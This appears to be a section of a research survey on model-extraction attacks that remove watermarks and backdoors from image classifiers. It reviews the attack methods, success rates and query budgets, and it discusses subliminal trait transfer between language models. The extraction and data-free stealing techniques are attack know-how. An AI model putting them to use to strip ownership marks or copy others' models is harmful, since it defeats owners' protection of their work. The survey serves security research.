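$$\mathcal{RE} = \inf_{l,\,\psi} \left| \frac{s_l \cdot r_l}{\lVert s_l \rVert \, \lVert r_l \rVert} \right|$$

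The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two summaries, so it is 0 when they are orthogonal and 1 when they point the same way. In practice, $\psi$ takes the average. The definition uses the lowest value across layers because Xiao and colleagues argue that orthogonality at any one layer is enough to make extraction fail. In the two-input example, the entanglement is 0 at the input layer, and therefore 0 overall. Xiao and colleagues also assume the attacker's queries follow the distribution of the domain data.

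The theorem is about linear models and extends to deep networks only by analogy, so the measure needs experimental support. Xiao and colleagues extracted surrogates from models with seven kinds of watermark or backdoor and found that the watermark success rate in the surrogate tended to be higher when entanglement was higher. For the backdoor-type tasks, the success rate dropped sharply once entanglement fell below 0.3. The kind of trigger mattered less, and even a simple sticker on the image transferred well when its entanglement was high.

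Xiao and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, in which they varied only the training of the source model. They marked CIFAR-10 models with out-of-domain images that all carried one label. With an entanglement of 0.19, surrogates gave the owner's label on 57% of the watermark images. When training raised the entanglement to 0.92, the rate rose to 92%. But a variant trained to keep the watermark images' representations close together reached 69% with an entanglement of only 0.04. Entanglement evidently helps the watermark survive, but a low value doesn't guarantee that it disappears.

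### A test with fresh surrogates

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) provides the clearest test of the off-distribution explanation. It covers three hyperdimensional classifiers and ordinary neural networks on four datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, spoken letters and smartphone motion data. Each source model learned 50 synthetic triggers with random labels. The triggers were geometric patterns for the image datasets and random vectors for the others. The researchers then queried each source model with a held-back fifth of the original training data and trained a surrogate of the same type on the hard labels it returned.

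Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the surrogates agreed with their source models on 85% to 98.5% of test inputs. In every combination, their trigger matches fell to about chance level, and none of the three runs reached the verification threshold. In one combination there was little watermark to remove, because the simplest hyperdimensional classifier had never learned its clothing watermark reliably.

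The study also allows a comparison with the last row of the two-input table. In a separate experiment, the researchers continued to train the source models themselves on the same held-back data. The results for the neural networks were:

| Dataset | Surrogate's agreement with source model | Matches expected by chance (of 50) | Matches needed at 1% false alarms | Matches, new surrogate | Matches, source model after further training |
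|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 5.0 | 11 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Clothing | 91.6% | 5.0 | 11 | 5.3 | 49.7 |
| Spoken letters | 93.5% | 1.9 | 7 | 3.0 | 50.0 |
| Motion data | 90.8% | 8.3 | 16 | 7.7 | 50.0 |

When trained on the same inputs, a model that started from scratch ended up without the watermark, while one that started from the marked parameters kept it almost intact. The labels also differed, because further training used the true labels and the surrogates used the source model's. But the two sets of labels mostly agree, so the starting point is by far the more likely cause of the difference.

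The researchers explain both results geometrically. Ordinary queries sample the boundaries between the task's classes and never probe the regions where the triggers lie, which are nearly orthogonal to the task data. A new surrogate therefore cannot learn the trigger labels. Further training changes the marked model mainly along directions that the task data span, so its response to the triggers stays largely intact. In one hyperdimensional classifier, the class vectors rotated by up to 24 degrees on average, and the model still matched at least 42 of the 50 triggers. The exception was the simplest classifier, which adds new examples directly into its class vectors. Its watermark often fell below the threshold after further training.

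All the surrogates in this study learned from hard labels, and all the queries came from the task's own data. More detailed outputs or a broader range of queries might have transferred more of the watermark to the surrogates.

### What can carry a watermark across

Real networks differ from the two-input example in that the same parameters affect many inputs. Suppose a surrogate $g$ takes one training step of size $\eta$ on a query $x_q$, and $x_w$ is a trigger. The surrogate's answer to the trigger changes by approximately

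$$\Delta g(x_w) \approx \eta\,\big[f(x_q) - g(x_q)\big]\ \nabla_\theta g(x_w) \cdot \nabla_\theta g(x_q)$$

In the example, the two gradients are the inputs $(0,1)$ and $(a,0)$, and their product is zero. In an image classifier, photographs and triggers pass through the same edge and texture filters, so the product is rarely zero, and training on ordinary photographs changes the surrogate's answers to triggers. But the watermark transfers only if this change favours the owner's label, and there is no reason why it should when the labels are random and the trigger images are abstract. If the label depends on features that the task also uses, the surrogate may learn the connection, and some owners design their watermarks to use this overlap.

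Soft labels could also help the watermark survive. Learning the triggers may slightly shift the source model's probabilities on ordinary images without changing the most probable class, and only soft labels would reveal this. The surrogate that recognised the digit 3 without ever seeing one shows how much soft labels can convey. But when Lukas and colleagues retrained surrogates on the source model's full probability vectors, Adi's watermark still disappeared on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

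A watermark can pass to the surrogate more directly when the queries resemble its triggers. Lukas and colleagues found that almost all the CIFAR-10 watermarks survived Knockoff Nets, which uses unrelated photographs as queries. The exceptions were the three parameter-encoding schemes. The surrogates were accurate enough for those three removals to count as successes, so poor copying doesn't explain why the behavioural watermarks survived. A likely reason is that a broad collection of photographs covers much more of the input space than ten classes of small pictures, and so reveals more of how the source model handles unusual inputs. Lukas and colleagues did not test this explanation.

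### Starting from a pretrained network

Lukas and colleagues found transfer learning especially effective at removing watermarks. They hypothesized that the surrogate reuses the pretrained network's low-level features, such as its edge detectors, instead of learning new ones from the source model's outputs. If the watermark depends on the source model's low-level features, the surrogate would not acquire them.

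Lukas and colleagues' main evidence is that the Jia watermark survived ordinary retraining but not transfer learning. Other results in the same comparison fit less well. On CIFAR-10, the Jia watermark also disappeared when the surrogate had a different architecture and random initial parameters, so the surrogate had to learn all its low-level features from the answers. On ImageNet, the Noise watermark, which adds a secret noise pattern to images, survived transfer learning but not retraining. Lukas and colleagues didn't measure which layers held the watermarks. Another possible explanation is that transfer learning takes less training and may slow or freeze the early layers, which gives the surrogate less time to learn features that are weak in the queries.

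Starting from a pretrained model could also work against the attacker. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered what they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's answers even when the answers are unrelated to the trait. In their best-known experiment, a language model that favoured a certain animal generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favour the same animal. Their theory requires both models to share an initialisation, meaning the parameters they had before this training.

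A short calculation shows why a shared initialisation matters. Suppose training has moved the source model's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$ from the common starting point, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the queried outputs at that point. The source model's answers have then changed by about $J\Delta$. A surrogate that takes one step from the same point to match those answers moves by $\delta = \eta J^\top J \Delta$, and

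$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The surrogate's step therefore never points away from the source model's, whatever the queries are about. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyzes a single training step using the same fact, that two models at the same starting point have identical derivatives. If they start from different points, the derivatives differ and the guarantee no longer holds.

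*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats a version of the experiment with image classifiers. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The source model learned to recognise digits through the ten outputs. A surrogate with the same initial parameters then learned only to match the source model's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, where guessing would give 10%. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that also helped with digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, although the surrogate matched the extra outputs just as well.

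This is an exception to the idea that a surrogate learns only what the queries are about. But a shared initialisation isn't enough by itself. Even if the source model and the surrogate in the two-input example both started at $(0,0)$, the surrogate would still output 0 on the trigger, because no parameter affects the outputs for both the queries and the trigger.

Researchers disagree about whether a shared initialisation is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between small language models that shared neither their initialisation nor the order of their training data, but it was much weaker. With identical starting models, 97% of surrogates favoured the animal more than any comparison model did, and their probability of naming it rose by a median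 of 35 percentage points. With a different initialisation and data order, only 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Soft labels produced more consistent transfer than hard ones, and with less training.

The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) saw it when they trained a small add-on to the model (LoRA) but not when they trained all the parameters. It also largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. However, Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they trained all the parameters of a smaller model.

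None of these experiments involved a watermark, and they give little reason to expect one to transfer to an attacker's model trained from random parameters. Transfer is more likely if the owner and the attacker both build on the same public pretrained network, because their models then share a starting point even though the attacker has no access to the source model's parameters. But a shared starting point and data order raised the clothing surrogates' agreement on noise only slightly. Adi's threshold for identifying a copy on CIFAR-10 is only about six trigger matches in 100 above chance. If trigger matches rose as much as the animal preference did between models that started out identical, the owner would recognise the copy easily, but a rise of 0.8 points would be too small to distinguish from chance.

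## How often has extraction removed the watermark in tests?

Two studies from the University of Waterloo provide most of the early evidence. The first, in 2019, attacked three kinds of behavioural watermark in image classifiers and removed them almost completely. The second, by Lukas and colleagues in 2021, covered eleven schemes. Three of its extraction methods, which queried the source model with domain data, removed the watermark in 55 of 66 tests.

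### An early attack on trigger sets

In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether an attacker could remove a trigger-set watermark just by training a new model on the source model's outputs. They used three watermarks. The first printed the word "TEST" at a fixed position on ordinary training images, and the second added a fixed pattern of random noise to them. In both, all the marked images had the same label. The third used 100 abstract images like Adi's, with labels covering all ten classes.

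Shafieinejad and colleagues split the training images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in half. The owner trained the source model on one half with the true labels. The attacker sent the other half to the source model and trained a surrogate on the outputs. The surrogate had the same architecture as the source model but started from random parameters. The attacker had no access to the true labels, the triggers or the source model's parameters. Shafieinejad and colleagues call the attacker's images public data, but these images came from the same benchmark as the owner's.

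The source models gave the owner's label on nearly 100% of the triggers. The surrogates did so far less often:

| Dataset | Watermark | Surrogate's watermark success rate | Loss of test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Printed word | 9.6% | 0.3 |
| MNIST | Noise | 8.5% | 0.2 |
| MNIST | Abstract images | 8.6% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Printed word | 8.1% | at most 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 3.4% | at most 3.7 |
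| CIFAR-10 | Abstract images | 20% | at most 3.7 |

Shafieinejad and colleagues aimed for what they call full removal, where the surrogate matches the triggers hardly more often than a model that guesses, which is about 10% of the time with ten classes. Five of the six surrogates met this standard. The sixth is doubtful, because a guessing model would match 20 or more of 100 abstract images only about 0.2% of the time. Lukas and colleagues later put the threshold for Adi's watermark on CIFAR-10 at 16 matches. They measured it on different networks, so the comparison is rough, but an owner using their threshold would have recognised the sixth surrogate as a copy.

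The attack worked better when the source model was more accurate, and here each source model had only half the usual training data. Shafieinejad and colleagues suggest that a weak source model passes on side effects of the watermark. The images with the printed word, for example, made up a tenth of the training data and all had one label, so that class appeared about twice as often as it should have. An inaccurate source model may predict that class too often, and a surrogate that learns to do the same would give the owner's label on some triggers without having learned anything about the printed word. This can't explain the result for the abstract images, though, because their labels covered every class.

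The designers of the noise watermark had objected that extraction would take too many queries, citing an estimate of 100 per parameter from Tramèr and colleagues' work on a small two-layer network. For a network with 138 million parameters, that would mean 13.8 billion queries. Shafieinejad and colleagues needed only 20,000 to 30,000 for a network with more than a million parameters, because their surrogate had to learn the task, not reconstruct the source model exactly.

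### Eleven schemes in one comparison

Lukas and colleagues published their comparison at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. Besides Adi, Jia, Blackmarks, DAWN and Uchida, it covers six other schemes:

- Content, Noise and Unrelated come from a single earlier paper. Content puts a white square on ordinary images, Noise adds a fixed noise pattern, and Unrelated uses images from a different domain, in this case handwritten characters. Each scheme gives all its triggers the same label.
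- Frontier Stitching alters images so that the source model misclassifies them or comes close to doing so, and then trains it to give the correct labels. A model that classifies enough of these images correctly counts as a copy.
- DeepMarks writes a message into the weights in much the same way as Uchida's scheme.
- DeepSigns writes its message into the activations of a hidden layer, by shifting their averages for chosen classes of image.

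Not all the designers had claimed that their watermarks would survive extraction. They did not specify whether their robustness claims covered extraction for seven of the schemes, and Adi's claim applied only to attackers with limited computing time. They claimed robustness against any removal attack for only three schemes, Jia, Frontier Stitching and DAWN.

The source models were a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, for ImageNet. The surrogate for cross-architecture retraining was a 121-layer DenseNet. Transfer learning started from a ResNet-101 that Google had trained on Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs. In Knockoff Nets, the attacker queried the source model with images from the same collection. In the other three methods, the attacker queried the source model with its entire training set, without the labels, and received the full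 probability vector for every image.

A watermark may fail a test merely because the owner chose poor settings for it. Lukas and colleagues therefore treated the choice of settings as a game between owner and attacker. They ran each attack setting $a$ on a list against each watermark setting $d$ and recorded a payoff $V(a,d)$. This was the surrogate's test accuracy if the attack succeeded and zero if it failed. The owner wants the payoff to be low and the attacker wants it to be high, so the outcome of the game is

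$$\min_{d}\,\max_{a}\,V(a,d)$$

A made-up example for CIFAR-10 shows how this works:

| | Watermark setting 1 | Watermark setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack setting A | 93 | 0 |
| Attack setting B | 91 | 90 |

If the owner chooses setting 1, the attacker's best reply is A, with a payoff of 93. Setting 2 defeats A, but B still produces a surrogate with 90% accuracy. The owner does better with setting 2, and the attacker replies with B. Neither can improve their result by switching alone, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium. The watermark counts as removed because it would survive only if one of the owner's settings had a column of zeros.

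The method gives the owner the best setting tested, but the lists of settings were often short. For Adi's scheme, Lukas and colleagues varied only the learning rate, between two values. For Noise on ImageNet, they tried two strengths of noise. The retraining attack used only the source model's training configuration. A removed watermark might therefore have survived with an untested setting, and a better attack setting might have removed some of the watermarks that survived.

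### What the attacks removed

The next table lists the datasets on which each attack removed each watermark while keeping the stealing loss within five points.

| Scheme | Retraining | Cross-architecture retraining | Transfer learning | Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | both | both | both | neither |
| Noise | both | both | CIFAR-10 | neither |
| Unrelated | both | both | both | neither |
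| Adi | both | both | both | neither |
| Jia | neither | CIFAR-10 | both | neither |
| Frontier Stitching | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | both | neither |
| Blackmarks | both (disputed) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | neither |
| DeepMarks | both | both | both | CIFAR-10 |
| DeepSigns | both | both | both | CIFAR-10 |
| Uchida | both | both | both | CIFAR-10 |
| DAWN | ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet (CIFAR-10 disputed) | not tested |
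| **Removed on CIFAR-10** | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| **Removed on ImageNet** | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0 of 10 |

On each dataset, every watermark was removed by at least one of the first three methods, except DAWN on CIFAR-10, which smooth retraining removed. Lukas and colleagues judged extraction the most effective of the removal approaches they tested.

Extraction even did better than some attacks that need the source model's parameters. Shafieinejad and colleagues had also proposed one such attack, which moves the parameters away from their existing values and then restores accuracy with further training. In the comparison of eleven schemes, it removed five watermarks on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. Other modifications removed all the watermarks this attack missed except Jia on ImageNet, but the attacker had to pick the right one for each scheme. For instance,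 only one kind of modification removed Uchida's watermark, and Lukas and colleagues had designed it for schemes of that type.

On ImageNet, the successful surrogates must have matched none of Adi's abstract trigger images, because a single match in 100 would have identified a copy. The results for the three parameter-encoding schemes are weaker evidence of how well extraction works, because a surrogate with a different architecture counts as clean almost by definition.

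An extraction attack can fail because the watermark survives or because the surrogate model is too inaccurate. In the Knockoff Nets tests on CIFAR-10, most of the watermarks survived. On ImageNet, the attack never produced an accurate surrogate, so those ten failures are no evidence that the watermarks can withstand it.

### The exceptions

The Jia watermark survived retraining on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but transfer learning removed it on both datasets. Lukas and colleagues attribute the removal to the surrogate's pretrained low-level features, but the surrogate also had a different architecture from the source model. Changing the architecture was enough on its own to remove the watermark on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet, where the attack with a DenseNet trained from scratch failed. The pretrained parameters, or the shorter training they allow, probably made the difference on ImageNet.

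A side effect of embedding may also explain some of the survival. Lukas and colleagues found that a source model marked with Jia or Content sometimes unlearned a whole class, which lowered its overall accuracy on ImageNet by only about 0.1%. The Jia triggers for ImageNet were pictures of tiger sharks with a small square added, labelled as hammerheads. If the source model also misclassified unmarked tiger sharks as hammerheads, ordinary queries would pass the same error to the surrogate, and the owner would count it as a match. This can't be the whole explanation, because the transfer-learning surrogates were trained on the same kind of answers and lost the watermark.

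Noise shows the opposite pattern on ImageNet, where retraining removed it and transfer learning did not. Lukas and colleagues give no reason, but the two attacks may have differed by only a few matches. The triggers were tiger sharks with added noise, labelled as stingrays. Benign models seldom make that mistake, so three matches in 100 are enough to identify a copy. On CIFAR-10, the triggers were noisy cats labelled as dogs, and the highest threshold was 49 matches. A surrogate with ten matches would count as a copy on ImageNet but could count as clean on CIFAR-10.

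The three watermarks that survived cross-architecture retraining on ImageNet were the three model-dependent schemes, Jia, Frontier Stitching and Blackmarks. In these schemes, the owner uses the source model to alter ordinary images into triggers, so the triggers stay close to the data that the attacker sends. This similarity may be why the surrogates learned them, though Lukas and colleagues did not test this.

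Lukas and colleagues warn that results may not carry over between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They generally found watermarks harder to remove on ImageNet, and suggest this is because the task is more complex and the attacks reduce accuracy more. DAWN is an exception, since ordinary retraining removed it on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

### Two contradictions in the published results

Lukas and colleagues report conflicting results for Blackmarks. Their results table shows that retraining removed it on both datasets, but in the text they describe it as robust against retraining and name adversarial training as the attack that defeats it.

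For ImageNet, the text may be right. Lukas and colleagues explain that they did not run the extraction version of adversarial training there on watermarks that retraining or transfer learning had already removed. If that version removed Blackmarks, the watermark must have survived retraining and transfer learning. All three model-dependent schemes would then have survived both forms of retraining on ImageNet. But adversarial training can also modify the source model directly, and the text doesn't make clear which version they meant.

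The second disagreement is about DAWN on CIFAR-10. The text states that transfer learning removed every watermark on that dataset, but the table shows that DAWN survived. Elsewhere in the text, Lukas and colleagues write that only smooth retraining removed DAWN on CIFAR-10, which agrees with the table. Transfer learning therefore probably removed ten of the eleven watermarks on that dataset.

Neither contradiction changes the overall results much. If the text is right on both points, the three methods that used domain data succeeded in 54 of 66 tests instead of 55. But the claim that transfer learning alone is enough on CIFAR-10 is less certain, because it depends entirely on DAWN.

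### Combining two attacks

No single attack removed all the watermarks on ImageNet. Transfer learning removed all except Noise and Blackmarks. Lukas and colleagues report that combining transfer learning with label smoothing removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets, while the surrogate models remained accurate.

Label smoothing trains a model on less certain answers. If $y$ is a hard label written as a vector, with a one for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere, and there are $K$ classes, the smoothed label is

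$$\tilde{y} = (1-\varepsilon)\,y + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Lukas and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the predicted class then has a probability of 0.73 and each of the other nine classes has 0.03.

They classify label smoothing as a model modification, which normally requires the source model's parameters. After transfer learning, though, the attacker has a surrogate model and can modify it freely, so black-box access to the source model is enough for both steps. The attacker also doesn't need to find out which watermarking scheme the owner chose, as they would if they had to pick a specific attack for each scheme.

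It is unclear why the extra step helps. For Noise on ImageNet, a small change might be enough, since a surrogate with only three matches still counts as a copy. There is also less evidence for the combined attack than for its parts, because the paper gives only the overall result, not the accuracy or number of matches for each scheme. The result for DAWN on CIFAR-10 is the hardest to assess. If the table is correct and transfer learning failed there, label smoothing must have removed the watermark. But according to another passage, only smooth retraining could remove it, though that passage may refer only to attacks used on their own.

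### How much the test conditions favoured the attacker

Lukas and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the source model's architecture, but this probably had little effect on their results. Cross-architecture retraining removed ten watermarks on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, while retraining with the same architecture removed nine on each. Guessing the wrong architecture may even help an attacker against a scheme like Jia.

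A bigger concern is that extraction had three times as much data as the attacks it outperformed. For extraction, Lukas and colleagues gave the attacker the owner's whole training set, because the method needs many images to produce an accurate surrogate. For attacks that modify the source model, they gave the attacker only a third of the set and the owner the rest. Some of the other attacks had true labels, however, which extraction lacked.

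The attacker also queried the source model with the images it was trained on, which a classifier usually labels more accurately than new ones. These source models mislabeled about a quarter of new ImageNet images. A real attacker with different images would therefore get more wrong labels, and their surrogate would probably be less accurate than the ones in the study.

Having the owner's training data affects the surrogate's accuracy more than the loss of the watermark. In the experiment by Shafieinejad and colleagues, the owner and attacker shared no training images, yet the surrogates still lost most or all of the watermark. Their largest loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 3.7 points, would also have met the five-point limit. So for trigger sets of printed marks, noise or abstract images, removal on CIFAR-10 doesn't depend on the attacker having the owner's data. The later tests on hyperdimensional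 classifiers and small neural networks, which used held-back images, also suggest that removal doesn't require the owner's data.

The ImageNet results depend much more on having a large amount of data. A successful attack there needed at least 500,000 images from the task's own distribution, and an attacker with fewer would have failed on accuracy even if the watermark had disappeared. Shafieinejad and colleagues tested only small images in ten classes, so their work doesn't independently check these results. The ImageNet results are therefore evidence that an attacker with a very large collection of suitable images can remove a watermark, but they provide little evidence about an attacker with a few thousand.

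These tests also don't settle what an attacker without domain data can do. Lukas and colleagues concluded from their Knockoff Nets results that domain data are crucial, but they left out the pretraining used in the original attack. A pretrained surrogate trained on the watermarked model's outputs for unrelated photographs might have reached the required accuracy on ImageNet. It is unclear whether it would also have lost the watermark, since surrogates trained with unrelated photographs in the CIFAR-10 tests tended to keep it.

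Tests can also overstate a watermark's strength by giving the attacker the owner's training set. *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features* (2024) makes this criticism of a later margin-based scheme, which requires the attacker to use the same training set as the source model. An attacker with other images from the same domain might remove such a watermark more easily.

### Schemes designed in response

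All eleven schemes, and the finding that none of them survived every attack, date from 2021 or earlier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) similarly concluded that the trigger-set schemes of the time failed to prove ownership as intended, and that their designers had tested them against too few attacks.

Later designers planned for extraction. *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (2022) cites Shafieinejad and colleagues for the claim that extraction defeats most model watermarks, and proposes marking the training data instead. In its experiments, such a mark could survive extraction. *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features* calls extraction the most powerful black-box attack and presents a watermark built to withstand it. The source model learns the trigger labels through features that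 also occur in ordinary images.

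## How much data and computing does it take?

In the comparison of eleven schemes, attackers who used extraction could query the source model with the owner's entire training set. Lukas and colleagues also measured how much less would be enough. They trained surrogates on different numbers of unlabelled images and recorded the test accuracy. A successful attack needed roughly these amounts:

| Dataset | Attack | Images needed | Share of training set | Images per class |
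|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Retraining | 20,000 | 40% | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Transfer learning | 5,000 | 10% | 500 |
| ImageNet | Either | at least 500,000 | at least 39% | at least 500 |

On CIFAR-10, starting from a pretrained network cut the data requirement to a quarter. On ImageNet, it helped only with fewer than about 250,000 images, and with that many images neither attack was accurate enough to succeed.

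The ImageNet figure probably depends heavily on the pretrained network, which dated from 2017. Lukas and colleagues mention later work in which networks pretrained on up to 300 million images adapted to ImageNet with as few as ten examples per class. That would be 10,000 images instead of 500,000, although that work did not involve removing watermarks.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Dehydration*, provide a partial check on the CIFAR-10 figures. They copied watermarked models with an accuracy of 93–94%, using between 2% and a third of the training images. One attack was ordinary extraction, and the other was the combination of transfer learning and label smoothing that had removed all eleven watermarks for Lukas and colleagues. The ranges cover three watermarks:

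| Training images | Accuracy after ordinary extraction | Accuracy after transfer learning with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (2%) | 46.5–48.8% | 45.5–46.6% |
| 2,500 (5%) | 58.7–63.5% | 53.5–56.6% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 70.1–72.4% | 65.6–67.4% |
| 16,667 (33%) | 81.8–86.7% | 78.5–78.9% |

The results for ordinary extraction fit the earlier estimate that retraining needs about 20,000 images, but the results for transfer learning do not. With 5,000 images, the surrogates were more than 20 points below the 89.2% accuracy that Lukas and colleagues required. The two teams may have used different pretrained networks, and label smoothing may also have reduced accuracy somewhat. Either way, an attacker can't count on 5,000 images being enough.

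Lu and colleagues write that the combined attack originally worked with a third of the training data, but Lukas and colleagues used the whole set for extraction, so the conditions here were harder than the original ones.

Their experiment also shows whether the watermarks survived, which the data measurements of Lukas and colleagues do not. Ordinary extraction removed Frontier Stitching with every amount of data. It removed the Noise watermark with 2% and 10% of the images but not with 5% or 33%, and the Jia watermark only with 10%. More data made the surrogates more accurate, but it did not consistently help or hinder watermark removal. The uneven results for Noise suggest that much depends on chance differences between training runs.

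### Why unrelated images are a poor substitute

An attacker with domain data has little need for true labels. The CIFAR-10 source models of Lukas and colleagues labelled about 94% of new images correctly, so their labels were nearly as good as human ones. Unrelated images are less useful to the attacker. A photograph of a house number, for example, fits none of the CIFAR-10 classes, and the source model's output for it reveals little about how the model distinguishes frogs from trucks.

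Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, measured how much the choice of images matters. They copied a CIFAR-10 model with an accuracy of 95.5%, using three other datasets as queries:

| Images used as queries | Surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs of other objects) | 93.5% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | at most 66.6% |
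| MNIST (handwritten digits) | at most 37.2% |

They also blended CIFAR-10 images with SVHN or MNIST images, pixel by pixel, and found that accuracy fell as the share of the unrelated image rose. *MAZE* (2020) reports that random noise works even worse, with surrogates trained on a CIFAR-10 model's outputs for noise reaching only 0.11 times that model's accuracy, about the same as guessing.

CIFAR-100 worked well even though it has different classes, probably because its creators took both datasets from the same large collection of tiny photographs. An attacker may therefore not need pictures of the same objects, as long as the pictures are of a similar kind. The difficulty of the task also matters. When Truong and colleagues copied a model that reads house numbers, random inputs alone gave the copy an accuracy of over 84%.

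A transfer set can also cover the classes unevenly. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* describes an attack that sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to a CIFAR-10 model. The model labelled few of them "deer" or "horse". The surrogate's accuracy was 11 and 17 points below the source model's on those two classes, and at most seven points below it on the others.

The same paper asks in its subtitle whether extraction is a real threat or a "boogeyman". It first repeats the Knockoff Nets attack, with pretrained surrogates, on five source models:

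| Source model's task | Source accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Stealing loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 74.6% | 72.2% | 2.4 |
| 200 bird species | 77.2% | 70.9% | 6.3 |
| Stages of an eye disease | 71.1% | 53.5% | 17.6 |
| Traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 6.4 |

By the five-point standard, only two of these surrogates would count as good copies. The attack was also easier because the owner and the attacker had both started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. The surrogate of a small traffic-sign model that its owner had trained from scratch reached only 54.5%, compared with 91.5% for the source model.

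Hard labels reduced the surrogate's accuracy most when there were many classes. In a separate test on the bird classifier, the surrogate's accuracy was 54.8% with full probabilities and 18.0% with labels alone. For traffic signs, accuracy barely changed. The owner can also recognise many of the attacker's queries. For four of the models, a filter trained to separate the owner's kind of image from ImageNet photographs detected 93–99% of the attacker's queries and accepted a similar share of legitimate ones. The filter failed for the general object classifier, whose ordinary images look much like the attacker's.

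Despite this evidence, the paper concludes that the threat to complex models is not overstated. It argues that a realistic attacker knows what the service does and can collect suitable images from public datasets, search engines or data vendors. The filter can detect such queries no better than chance. Limiting the number of queries would slow the attacker down but also inconvenience honest users.

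Truong and colleagues dispute the assumption about data. They argue that the most valuable models are often valuable because their owners hold data that nobody else can easily get, so collecting a good substitute could cost nearly as much as building a model from scratch. The disagreement is mostly about which models are being copied, since photographs of birds, for example, are easier to find than scans of a rare disease.

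### Extraction without any images

Truong and colleagues' answer to the shortage of data was to generate the queries. Their attack uses a second neural network, the generator $G$, which turns a list of random numbers $r$ into an image. The attacker trains the surrogate $g$ to agree with the source model $f$ on these images, and trains the generator to produce images on which they disagree:

$$\min_{g}\,\max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_r\big[\lVert f(G(r)) - g(G(r)) \rVert_1\big]$$

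The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' raw scores. The service returns only probabilities, but the attacker can estimate the raw scores from them. The logarithm of each probability equals the raw score minus a constant that is the same for every class. Subtracting the average of the logarithms removes the constant and leaves almost exactly the raw scores, because those scores average close to zero in trained networks. When Truong and colleagues skipped this correction, the CIFAR-10 surrogate's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.2%.

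Training the generator is harder than training the surrogate. The attacker has to know how the disagreement $L$ would change if the image changed slightly, and that depends on the inside of the source model. Truong and colleagues estimate it by querying the same image twice, once as it is and once after a small step of size $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$:

$$\nabla L(x) \approx d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u$$

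Here $d$ is the number of values in the image. A single direction gives a very rough estimate, but it points towards more disagreement, which was enough. Each round had five training steps for the surrogate and one for the generator, so five of every seven queries trained the surrogate. With ten directions per estimate, only five of every sixteen did. The rough estimate needed 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the more precise one needed 20 million.

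On house numbers, two million queries produced a surrogate with 95.2% accuracy, one point below the source model. On CIFAR-10, 20 million queries gave 88.1% and 30 million gave 89.9%, against 95.5% for the source model. Even the larger budget leaves a stealing loss of 5.6 points, just over the limit that Lukas and colleagues set for a successful attack. The attack therefore replaces 5,000 to 20,000 real images with at least a thousand times as many queries. These budgets exclude the queries used to find good training settings.

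Later researchers mainly tried to save queries. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, train two surrogates, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and have the generator make images on which those two disagree. This works because of the triangle inequality:

$$\lVert g_1(x) - g_2(x) \rVert \le \lVert g_1(x) - f(x) \rVert + \lVert g_2(x) - f(x) \rVert$$

If the surrogates give different outputs for an image, at least one of them must also differ from the source model. The attacker has full access to both surrogates, so they can calculate the generator's gradient without extra queries. The method also works with hard labels, which are too coarse for the two-query estimate. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes further variants, including one that reuses images from near the boundaries between classes to reduce the resources needed.

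*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) also generates images near the boundaries, where each answer is more likely to correct the surrogate. When the two models already agree on an image, the attacker flips or rotates it and keeps the old label, which adds training examples without more queries. With 30,000 queries and hard labels, the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 43.9%, more than rival methods achieved with 50,000 or more. Such a surrogate may be useful for constructing adversarial examples, one of the main purposes of this research, but it can't replace the original model.

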